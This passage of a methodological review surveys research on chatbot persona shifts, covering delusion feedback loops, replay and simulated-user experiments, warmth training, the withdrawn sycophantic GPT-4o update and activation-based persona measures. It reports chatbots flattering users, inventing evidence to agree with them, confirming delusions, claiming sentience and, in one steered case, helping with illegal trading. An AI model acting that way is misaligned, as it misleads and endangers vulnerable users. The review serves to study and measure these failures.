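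Both mechanisms may also operate at once. *Markov-Modulated Hawkes Processes for Sporadic and Bursty Event Occurrences* (Wu, Ward and colleagues, 2019) combines them in a model with two hidden states. Events occur at a constant low rate in the inactive state, while in the active state each event makes further events more likely. The model described emails between pairs of people at a university better than earlier models did. An analyst could adapt it to personas by letting affectionate messages reinforce each other only during role-play, so that a stray "love you, thanks!" in a coding session would have no lasting effect.

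### Theories of mutual amplification

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the feedback theory that the delusion model tests. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. In this account, a chatbot tends to agree with its user and adapt to the conversation so far, while the user tends to favour confirming evidence and see the chatbot as human-like. Agreement strengthens the user's belief, the user expresses it more strongly, and the stronger wording shapes the next reply. These beliefs can be about the chatbot itself, so the same loop could deepen a user's attachment to a persona.

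They illustrated the loop with 300 simulated conversations, each beginning with a user who suspects colleagues of leaving them out of lunch. GPT-4o-mini played both the user, with varying levels of paranoia, and a chatbot with one of six personas, and rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. The chatbot's rating predicted the user's next rating (a coefficient of 0.374), and the user's rating predicted the chatbot's (0.450). Both estimates adjust for each speaker's own previous rating, the pairing of personas and the position in the conversation.

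The researchers know every instruction that the two simulated speakers received, which is a clear advantage over donated logs, but those instructions could still influence both speakers at once. If some pairings made both speakers steadily more paranoid, adjusting for each pairing's average level and a shared trend over time would not fully remove the effect. The same model also played both speakers and produced the ratings. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and they describe much of their proposal as speculative.

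Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a feedback loop can form even when the user is rational. Their simulated user starts with a 50% belief in a claim, such as "vaccines are safe". In each round, she states an opinion for or against the claim, and the probability that she speaks in favor equals her current belief in it. The chatbot replies with one piece of evidence, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. An impartial chatbot picks one of two true findings at random. A sycophantic one gives whatever evidence best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make it up.

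Each finding is right 60% of the time, so a reply that supports the false view multiplies the user's odds on that view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, twelve more replies for the false view than for the true one take the user past 99% confidence, the threshold for what Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. The chance of ever reaching that threshold is under 1% with an impartial chatbot and about half with one that is always sycophantic. With the sycophantic chatbot, an early reply in favour of the false view makes the user more likely to state that view next, which brings more support for it.

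Across 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, spirals were already more common than with an impartial chatbot when one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that made up findings at random, without regard to the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every level. False information alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the way the chatbot responds to the user also matters.

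Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. One was to restrict the chatbot to true findings, but it could still select those that agreed with the user. The other was to make the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She was then much harder to mislead, but she still spiralled more often than the baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy was obvious enough for her to discount it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly finds that if a chatbot offers only examples that fit the user's hypothesis, a rational user who assumes they are a fair sample grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

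These simulations show that feedback can mislead a rational user under the stated assumptions, but they don't show that it explains the donated logs. They also apply more easily to persona shifts that involve a claim someone can believe more or less strongly, such as "This chatbot is conscious", than to shifts such as a romance, which isn't a claim. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) similarly criticises feedback accounts in general for concentrating on beliefs.

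The simulated chatbot also lacks the pathway that was strongest in the logs, the influence of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. It has no memory of its own replies, so if the user voices a doubt, a sycophantic reply will support the doubt at once. In the model that Mehta and colleagues fitted, the chatbot's earlier endorsements would still raise the odds of another one.

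## Experiments that control the user's message

In a log, whatever led the user to write a message may also have led the chatbot to answer as it did. An experiment can rule this out because the researcher decides what the chatbot receives. Most experiments so far compare chatbots by giving them the same input. Far fewer measure the effect of a user's message, which requires keeping the chatbot and the earlier conversation the same and changing only the latest message.

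Three designs are in use:

| Design | What every chatbot gets | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recorded conversation up to one user message, including another chatbot's replies | Only the next reply |
| Script | The same user messages in the same order | All the chatbot's replies, and so the history behind each later message |
| Simulated user | A user played by a language model with the same instructions, and often the same opening message | Everything either party writes after the opening |

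### Replaying real conversations

For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues took 589 histories of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users who had donated logs. The model under test writes one reply to each user message, but the conversation always continues with the original chatbot's reply, so an odd reply from the tested model can't affect its later ones.

The researchers chose each history because it contained one of 16 behaviours, and scored the new replies for that behaviour. These are the results for some of the models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok):

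| Model | Relationship behaviour | Romance | Sentience claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.1% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1% | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 11.8% | 26.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6% | 10.7% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.0% | 31.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 36.0% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 53.4% | 71.9% | 66.2% |
| Original replies | 67.0% | 90.8% | 81.1% |

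Every model got the same histories, so the range from 7.1% to 53.4% reflects differences between the models. Newer or larger models did not always show less relationship behaviour. GPT-4o showed 14 percentage points more than the older GPT-4 Turbo, whichever participant the researchers left out, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed twice as much as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The romance column is a better guide than the combined one because the combined one includes platonic affinity, the code that human raters could barely agree on. The models also rank differently on romance than on sentience claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 was romantic less often than GPT-5.4 Nano but claimed sentience more often. But the histories for romance came from only six users, so small differences in that column mean little.

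These percentages are averages over all the user messages in the selected histories, so they are not contingencies. Sorting the new replies by the kind of message they answer would give a contingency, and it would avoid one problem with the logs, where a user may have regenerated a reply until a romantic one appeared. But declarations of love would still come after different histories than other messages do.

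GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies. When Moore and colleagues ran it again on the same histories, relationship behaviour fell from 67.0% to 36.0%. They expected a fall because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations. For example, a chatbot that gives a romantic reply half the time, at every point in every conversation, will by luck produce some stretches of ten replies with eight or more romantic ones. About 82% of the replies in those stretches will be romantic. If a researcher collects only those stretches and runs the chatbot again, the rate will return to 50%, although the chatbot has not changed.

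Selection may not explain the whole gap. The rerun had no saved memory or ChatGPT system prompt, and it used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, while many users had talked to later versions. Rerunning GPT-4o on randomly chosen histories would help separate these explanations, because any gap that remained could not come from selection.

A newer model should therefore be compared with the rerun rather than the original replies. GPT-5.4 showed 56 points less relationship behaviour than the original replies, but only 25 points less than GPT-4o did when rerun on the same histories.

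### Longer histories and borrowed replies

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 messages from before the start of each history. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of the relevant replies, up from 30.0%. Longer histories also contain more of the original chatbot's behaviour, which GPT-5.4 might simply have continued. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

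P(behaviour) = α + β₁ × (added messages / 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with the behaviour / 0.1)

For relationship behaviour, β₁ was the increase of about 6 percentage points already mentioned. It was about 4 points for delusional behaviour and −4 points for discouraging harm.

The researchers conclude that length has an effect beyond the earlier replies, but the regression doesn't quite establish this. It controls for the share of earlier replies that show the behaviour, but not for their number, which grows as the conversation gets longer. If 40% of the replies are affectionate, another 100 messages, half of them replies, add about 20 affectionate replies, and their effect appears in the regression as an effect of length. A regression that controlled for the number of such replies, or an experiment that added only practical messages, would be a better test.

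The mix of histories also changes with length. A reply can be tested with 400 extra messages only if at least 400 messages came before it, so the longest tests all come from late in long conversations. The researchers repeated the analysis using the same histories at every length for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for relationship behaviour.

Another difficulty is that the model has to continue another model's words. If GPT-5.4 receives nine affectionate replies from GPT-4o as if they were its own, it may stay affectionate to be consistent with them, although it would never have written them. Its 21.1% for romance therefore measures how readily it continues a romance and is weak evidence of how readily it starts one. The comparison with GPT-4o may also be uneven, since GPT-4o was mostly continuing its own words.

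*DelusionEval* can't separate the influence of the borrowed replies from that of the user's messages. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method called Turn Surgery that could separate them. The researchers replace one of a model's earlier replies with a neutral placeholder, send the recorded user messages again and have the same model rewrite all its later replies. The change in the final reply's score is the effect of the replaced reply. Scoring the final reply with a romance code would show whether a single "I love you too" keeps a romance going. However, the recorded messages may stop making sense if they refer to something that is no longer in the chatbot's replies.

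### The same script for every chatbot

When the user's messages are scripted, each chatbot builds on its own earlier replies from the start of the conversation. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who gradually became psychotic. Four raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22, while four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did.

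Three of the models changed on day 21 or 22. Something in those messages may have prompted the change, or the warning signs may have built up until they were hard to miss. The script can't separate these explanations, because message 21 always came after the same 20 messages. Sending message 21 to a fresh copy of each model on day 5 would help. Each model also had only one conversation, so the results don't show how much the day of the change would vary if the researchers ran the script again.

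Scripts can also make the user behave unnaturally. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised the user to stop or limit his conversations with chatbots on 28 of the 30 days, but he carried on as if it had said nothing.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used a much shorter script and varied its first message to measure its effect. In the main condition, they told the model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. The prompt did not contain the words "consciousness" or "you". After the model replied, they asked what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience" at that moment. In the three control conditions, they first asked for a history of the Roman Empire, first asked for ideas about consciousness, or left out the first message.

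Berg and colleagues ran each condition 50 times on seven models. Six claimed an experience in 66–100% of trials after the main prompt and in at most 2% in any control condition. The seventh, Claude Opus 4, claimed one every time it got the question alone, so the main prompt could not raise its rate. Its rate fell to 22% after the request for ideas about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that open talk of consciousness triggers a disclaimer the model learned in training.

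For the other six models, the first message clearly changed the rate of experience claims, but it is less clear which part of the message did so. The main prompt also included an instruction to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", and the usual disclaimer ("As an AI language model, I do not have...") could count as one. None of the control prompts contained that instruction. A prompt to focus on a candle flame, with the same ban on explanations, would test whether the effect depends on the model focusing on itself.

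The judge received only the final question and answer, so the first message could not bias its labels. Some answers were still hard to classify. One answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which counted as a claim of experience, included the words "The loop is the being. The being is this." A stricter codebook might have excluded it.

### Rival readings of the experience claims

The simplest explanation for these claims is that the model is playing along. To test this, Berg and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on another model, Llama 3.3 70B. This tool breaks a model's activity down into patterns, called features, which researchers can label and then turn up or down. The team picked features labeled as related to deception and role-play, gave the model the main prompt, and asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials with these features turned down and in 16% with them turned up.

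Turning up the role-play features made claims of having experiences less common, the opposite of what we would expect if the claims were role-play. Berg and colleagues take this to suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences. The model was also more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with the same features turned down (0.44) than with them turned up (0.20), which they see as a sign that the features track honesty.

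*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) offers a different explanation. Models learn from a vast amount of text in which people describe their own experiences, and they may reproduce this language without representing it as a performance. The deception features would then have no performance to respond to. Berg and colleagues list this possibility as a limitation of their experiment, which can't rule it out.

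*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a broader form of the role-play explanation to Murray Shanahan and colleagues. On this view, a model always plays some character, and the same model can play one that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. Turning down a feature for overt pretending would then change which character the model plays, without revealing a speaker behind the characters. Because this view fits both the 96% and the 16%, the steering result can't count for or against it.

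A third possibility is that turning the features down weakens the model's trained habit of denying consciousness. Berg and colleagues reply that the same change did not make the model more likely to produce violent, sexual or other content that training discourages. It also produced no claims of experience after the control prompts. This is evidence against the change weakening trained habits in general, but denying consciousness could depend on different features from refusing violent requests. They acknowledge that a proper test would need to compare the same model before and after post-training.

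A later paper, *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026), reports that answers vary more between samples after this kind of prompt than after factual or unrelated philosophical questions. One reply per prompt is therefore a poor guide to what a model usually says about itself.

### Users played by a language model

Unlike scripts, simulated users can respond to what the chatbot says. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, AnthroBench, which measures 14 human-like behaviours, including claims to have feelings, a body or a relationship with the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four models from 2024. Each conversation had five exchanges and began with a prepared message, such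 as a question about what the chatbot most enjoyed doing as a child.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as evidence that such behaviours need several exchanges to emerge, but a behaviour that was equally likely in every reply would often show the same pattern. With a constant 10% chance per reply, 76% of first appearances would come after the first reply, and the figure would be over 50% for any constant rate below about 48%. Comparing the rate in the first reply with the rate in the fifth would be more informative.

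They also calculated a relative transition probability for each pair of behaviour categories, A and B:

P(B in the next reply | A in this reply) − P(B in the next reply)

The lag-2 contingency relates one chatbot reply to the next, leaving out the user's message in between. It was positive for all four categories of behaviour, meaning that after one human-like reply, another was more likely than usual. The increase was largest for claims about feelings and bodies, which were fairly rare.

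Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a rare behaviour may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation. The conversation's topic could also explain the result. An opening question about the chatbot's childhood may lead the chatbot to claim it had one, and the simulated user will probably ask about childhood again. Comparing only conversations with the same opening message would remove part of this effect, and replacing the first human-like reply with a neutral one would test their suggestion directly.

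In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of what the user says. They created 30 fictional users and simulated each in two versions. In both, the user moved from small talk through growing distress to thoughts of harm. In one version, the user also held a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was sentient. The study covered six models and 4,200 conversations.

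With a delusional user, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53–61% for three smaller open models. Without the delusion, the rate was below 6% for every model. This difference is partly due to how the replies were coded, because a chatbot has little opportunity to confirm a delusion if the user hasn't expressed one.

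A fairer comparison is how often the chatbot directed the user to help in the final phase, when users in both versions expressed thoughts of harm. OLMo-3-7B did so at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B intervened more when the user was delusional. The same difference in what users say can therefore have opposite effects on different models, and pooling logs from several models would hide this.

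These differences are effects of the whole conversation, and the last message may have contributed little. Each pair of conversations begins with the same messages, but the simulated user then reacts to the chatbot. By the final phase, one chatbot may have gone along with a delusion for many replies. Aquilina and colleagues point out this problem in their tests of possible remedies and say a stronger design would replay frozen histories or generate alternative replies from the same point. Both points also apply to their main comparison.

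### The app and the API

Nearly all of these experiments use an API, the connection through which software sends text to a model, while most people use an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere, tested whether this matters by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through the API. The conversations started from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and similar subjects. After the opening, Kimi K2, another language model, played the user for 20 exchanges. Research assistants copied each message into the website by hand.

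GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much sycophancy, escalation and other negative behaviour through the API as on the website. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Replay tests through the API could therefore overstate or understate what people see on the website, and no single correction would fix this.

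Only the opening message was the same, so small early differences may have grown as the simulated user reacted to them. The first replies are the cleanest comparison, but 14 per version are too few to show much. The audit also didn't measure claims of consciousness, although the benchmark it was based on does, so it can't show whether those claims differ between the app and the API.

The researchers compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with August results for the same opening messages. In August, negative behaviours were about ten times as common as positive ones, such as pushing back or suggesting help. By October, positive behaviours were more common by a similar margin, although the model's name in the API was the same. An experiment therefore needs to run all its conditions over the same few days, or the effect of a change to the model could be mistaken for an effect of the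 user's message.

### Changing a single message

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, changed one user message while keeping the history the same. They first simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with various psychological vulnerabilities. In each conversation, they looked for the first reply that a judge scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. They then generated two new replies at that point, one to the original user message and one to a calmer version of it.

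Across 482 conversations, replies to the calmer version were much less concerning than new replies to the original message. The published *t* statistic of −38.29 implies an average drop of about 1.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. Generating a new reply to the original message was an important precaution because the researchers had chosen these points for their bad first replies, and a second attempt would often be better anyway, as when Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o. Since both replies were new, that improvement affects both sides of the comparison.

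In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one and continued the conversation. The next reply improved by only about 0.4 standard deviations, but some of the improvement remained five exchanges later. This fits the estimates from donated logs, in which the chatbot's own earlier messages had a longer-lasting influence than the user's. But the continued conversations also included new user messages, so a calmer user may account for part of the lasting improvement.

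The first experiment is good evidence that the latest user message matters when a conversation is going wrong. It doesn't show how much messages matter elsewhere, because the researchers tested only points that had already produced a concerning reply. The outcome was a severity score, so the result can't be compared with the probabilities from logs. A calmer rewrite can also change several things at once, including the user's tone, beliefs and requests.

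An experiment on persona shifts could use the same method with specific user moves. For each history *h*, it would estimate

effect = P(romantic reply | *h*, "I love you") − P(romantic reply | *h*, comparison message)

The choice of comparison message matters as much in experiments as it does in logs. Comparing a declaration of love with a practical question would measure the effect of declaring love instead of changing the subject. An equally warm comparison message, such as "You've been so kind to me", would come closer to isolating the effect of the romantic content. All the messages should be similar in length and plausible for a user to write at that point.

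The researcher should choose histories without regard to the reply that followed. It would also help to test two groups of histories separately. Replacing the declaration in histories where the user declared love shows how much it contributed to persona shifts in those conversations. Adding a declaration to ordinary histories shows what would happen if other users declared love. The two effects could differ greatly, because people tend to declare love when a conversation is already affectionate.

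Suppose 60% of declarations in a log get a romantic reply, compared with 10% of other messages. If replacing the declarations with warm but unromantic messages lowers the rate only to 50%, most of the contingency came from the earlier conversation. If the rate falls to 15%, most of the contingency came from the declarations.

One reply to each message is too few to estimate the effect in any one history. If the probabilities of a persona shift after the two messages are 0.60 and 0.10, the margin of error for the difference would be about 25 percentage points with 20 replies to each message and about 11 with 100. Estimating the average effect over many histories takes fewer replies per history. With 200 independent histories and an effect that varies between them with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be about 9 points with one reply to each message, 5 with ten and 4 with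 100. Ten replies would therefore be enough for the average, and adding histories, preferably from new users, would then help more than adding replies.

With four alternative messages, that makes 8,000 replies. In *DelusionEval*, generating and scoring roughly 6,000 replies cost between $34 and $228 for most models, so the experiment is probably affordable. Blind labelling and hand checks in each condition would guard against the judge errors that also affect log analysis.

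The researcher could also run every history a second time with the chatbot's earlier affectionate replies replaced by neutral ones. If "I love you" gets a romantic reply only when the affectionate replies are present, the message continues an existing persona. If it gets one either way, it can start the shift by itself. Sending the same few neutral messages afterwards would show how long the new persona lasts.

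Outside researchers would have to run most of these experiments through an API, because apps don't normally let users rewrite what the chatbot said earlier. AI companies could run the same experiments with the app's system prompt and saved memory in place.

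## What contingencies show about training

If two models consistently answer the same text differently, then the models, their settings or the hidden instructions that companies add must differ. In the replay test, Grok 4.20 was romantic more than three times as often as GPT-5.4. The two models differ in training text, design and post-training, and any of these could have caused the gap, so the result doesn't show that xAI trained its model to be romantic or that OpenAI trained its model not to be.

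A contingency in a single model is also hard to trace to a stage of training. A hypothetical base model, trained only to predict text, continues a declaration of love with a romantic reply 70% of the time and any other message with one 10% of the time. After post-training, the figures are 20% and 1%, so the odds ratio rises from 21 to about 25. An analyst with logs from only the finished model would find that a declaration multiplied the odds of a romantic reply by about 25, and could easily blame post-training, even though it made romantic replies much rarer.

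### Four explanations

Chatbots might return a declaration of love because people do. Pretraining text includes novels, scripts and forum posts in which people often answer "I love you" in kind, and a model trained on such text may do the same.

Preference training could also be responsible. If the people or AI systems that compare replies favour those that share the user's mood and opinions, the model learns to match the user, and returning affection is one way to do that.

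Developers also shape the persona on purpose, a practice researchers call character training. They may use example dialogues and written principles to train a chatbot to be warm, to decline romance or to say that it has no feelings.

The chatbot may instead be doing what the user wants. "Be my boyfriend" is an instruction, and a model may treat "I love you" as an invitation to continue a scene.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
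|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The base model already shows the contingency, most strongly when the conversation reads like fiction | The contingency appears only after post-training |
| Preference training | The contingency grows during preference training and extends to the user's opinions and moods | The contingency is the same before and after preference training |
| Character or safety training | Rates change when developers retrain the persona, and replies stay consistent however the user words the message | Retraining the persona makes no difference |
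| Compliance with a role | The chatbot adopts unromantic roles just as readily, and drops a role on request | Shifts are as common when the user has asked for no role-play |

More than one of these can be true. For example, a model learns to follow instructions in post-training, but it can play a jealous boyfriend only because its pretraining data included text about jealous boyfriends.

A useful test is to send opposite claims, such as "You're obviously conscious" and "You're obviously not conscious", after the same conversation history. If the chatbot claims to be sentient 40% of the time after the first and 2% after the second, it is following the user. If the figure is 20% after both, it has a fairly steady way of describing itself, probably from character training. Imitation, preference training and compliance would all make a chatbot follow the user, so researchers have to change the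 training itself to find out why it does.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, changed only one part of post-training. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs and compared each with its original version.

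The models trained to be warm made more mistakes than the originals on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. On plain questions, the error rate rose by about 7 percentage points on average, less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. When the user added a wrong answer of their own ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. About 7 of those points were there without the wrong answer, so only about 4 depend on the user's mistaken belief, and the full 11 overstates how much the training made the models agree with users.

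Sadness in the user's message widened the gap to 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 points for messages with no personal content. Messages expressing closeness to the chatbot, the nearest thing in this study to a declaration of love, made no significant difference.

To check whether any extra training would have had the same effect, the researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. Depending on the test, those models made up to 3 points more errors than the originals or up to 13 points fewer. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Warmth itself is therefore the most likely cause.

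The result shows that a model can become more agreeable without preference training, since nobody rewarded these models for pleasing a user. It is less clear why warmth had this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model trained to sound warm may pick up that habit from warm human speech in its pretraining data, so both character training and imitation would be involved. Some of the rewritten replies may also have softened a correction without the researchers noticing.

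When the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead, two models showed a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. A company can quickly change a hidden prompt, and in a log that change could look like a newly trained model.

The study measured factual errors, not romance or sentience claims. A replay test on the original and warm versions of each model would show whether warmth training also changes how the model answers "I love you".

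### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published guidelines, cites this as an example of a model failing to do so. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together these changes had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

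This is the best-known case for the preference-training explanation, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. The changes were released together, and outsiders can't retrain the model without the ratings to measure their effect. The failure was also general flattery and excessive agreement, which doesn't necessarily lead a model to declare love for a user.

The withdrawn update can't explain most of what researchers have found with GPT-4o. Adele Lopez dated the increase in "awakened" personas to the start of April or earlier, weeks before the update. The replay test also used a version from before the update, and that version was romantic in half of its scored replies to romantic histories.

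A withdrawn update is still useful to anyone with dated logs. If a behaviour becomes more common when the update arrives and less common when the company removes it, a gradual change in the users is an unlikely cause. The analyst could compare each user's conversations before, during and after the update, although an update that lasted only a few days would leave few declarations of love to compare. The analyst would also need to check that users didn't start testing the chatbot after reading about its flattery.

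### Measuring a persona inside the model

At each step of processing text, a model computes thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, then look for a direction in which the point moves when the persona changes. They can then measure the persona without asking a judge to label every reply.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to do this for single traits, such as sycophancy. The calculation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, is a difference between two averages:

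persona vector = average activation when the model shows the trait − average activation when it doesn't

Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also track a model's position along the vector during a conversation, or compare that position before and after a round of training. The comparison across training could show which stage made a model more sycophantic.

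Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the idea from single traits to the whole default persona. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, answering 240 questions under five different prompts for each character. A language model judged which replies were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those replies. They then calculated

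Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the characters

The axis lined up well with the main way the characters differed. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were near the default assistant, and bards and ghosts were far from it. In Gemma, the characters at the far end included a romantic and a prophet, two kinds of persona that also appear in the donated logs.

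The axis measures how far a model is from its default persona, but not which persona it has moved to. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the default, although the demon gives more harmful answers. Across thousands of short conversations, the position of the model's first reply on the axis correlated with how often it gave a harmful answer to the next question (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for roughly 15–27% of the variation. A monitor based on this axis might detect that a chatbot had stopped behaving like an assistant, but identifying the persona it had adopted would require another measure.

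To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues pushed the models along it. When they told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. After a push away from the assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style reminiscent of the "awakened" personas on Reddit.

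Unless pushed, the models usually did the job they were given while still calling themselves language models. Following an instruction to act as a lawyer or an economist is therefore different from taking on that person's identity, and a study that counts both as role adoption will not distinguish them.

### Base models and what they already contain

If romance and role-play come from human text, the relevant characters should exist in a model before post-training. Lu and colleagues tested this by applying the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to their base models. Base models don't hold conversations, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to". When pushed towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often described a spiritual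 or religious purpose.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona comes mostly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds features such as being an AI. The pushing experiment is good evidence for this, since a direction with no meaning in the base models would not have changed their completions so consistently.

The similarity between Gemma's base and finished models is also weaker evidence than it looks. The main directions that separate the characters were nearly identical in the two models, but the base model was reading replies that the finished model had written, rather than playing the characters itself. A ghost and a consultant use different words, so any competent language model would separate those replies in much the same way.

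Neither result shows that a base model has the contingency. A model can be able to produce both a lover persona and a consultant persona without "I love you" making the lover more likely. To test for the contingency, researchers could format recorded conversations as plain scripts, have a base model continue them after either a declaration of love or a neutral message, and give the finished model the same conversations. They should also vary the second speaker's label, because a base model will probably continue a script between "User" and "AI assistant" differently from one between "Sam" and "Alex".

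### Position and change

Lu and colleagues also measured which user messages come before a move away from the assistant. They simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with three language models playing the user. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing, but moved away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness.

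The researchers then converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used these to predict two things about the next reply:

- its position on the axis, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77
- the change in position since the model's previous reply, with an R² of only 0.10

R² is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. A user's message can predict a chatbot's position well even when that position hardly changes. For example, if a user has been confiding in a chatbot for twenty messages and it has long since settled into the role of sole confidant, the next sad message predicts a reply far from the assistant end, but the chatbot was already there. A persona shift is a change in position, so the R² of 0.10 for change is more relevant here than the much higher figures for position.

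The researchers read the two results as showing that a model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and not on where the model was before. That is possible. Suppose each reply's position is the pull of the latest message plus random noise, with no memory at all. If the pulls of successive messages have a correlation of *r*, and the noise has *s* times the variance of the pull, then

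R² for position = 1 / (1 + s)

R² for change = (1 − r)² / [2(1 − r) + 2s]

An R² of 0.65 for position gives an *s* of about 0.54. With an *r* of 0.55, the R² for change is then 0.10, as in the study. The low R² for change is therefore not evidence against a strong effect of the latest message.

But the same two results could arise even if the latest message had no effect. Suppose replies in coding conversations are always near the assistant end and replies in conversations about emotional problems are always far from it, whatever the user has just written. A message's text would then predict the reply's position well, because it indicates the kind of conversation, but it wouldn't predict the change in position at all. The donated logs had the same pooling problem, with users in place of topics.

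The simulated users were also reacting to what the models had said. Lu and colleagues give an example of a trigger message that begins "You're still hedging", which describes the model's previous reply. Some of the information that seems to come from the user's message may therefore be about the persona the model had already adopted.

A regression that includes the previous position would help to separate these possibilities:

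position now = α + β × message + φ × previous position

A turn-level analysis should compare messages within the same conversation. A φ near 0 would support the researchers' reading, while a φ near 1 would mean that the persona mostly stays where it is. A better test would swap the latest message and keep the earlier history fixed. Every reply has a position on the axis, even one with nothing romantic in it, so this test could detect small effects with fewer replies than a test that counts romantic replies.

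Four main kinds of message tended to come before positions far from the assistant: pressing the model to reflect on its own nature, demanding that it describe experiences, asking it to write in a particular voice, and disclosing emotional vulnerability. Requests for defined tasks, technical questions, editing requests and practical how-to questions came before positions near the assistant. The first four are candidates for coding in a log study. None of them requires a declaration of love, so a study that codes only explicit romance or personhood could miss much of what comes before a shift.

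One conversation suggests that practical messages can return a chatbot to its assistant persona. The researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information for illegal trading, and it complied with several unethical requests. After some ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the assistant's normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. In the delusion model that Mehta and colleagues fitted, by contrast, the chatbot's own earlier replies sustained the behaviour. However, the Qwen result comes from a single case, and a broker role is easier to drop than a romantic one that has lasted a month.

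### Limiting how far the persona can move

To test whether these movements cause the behaviour, Lu and colleagues prevented them, using a method they call activation capping:

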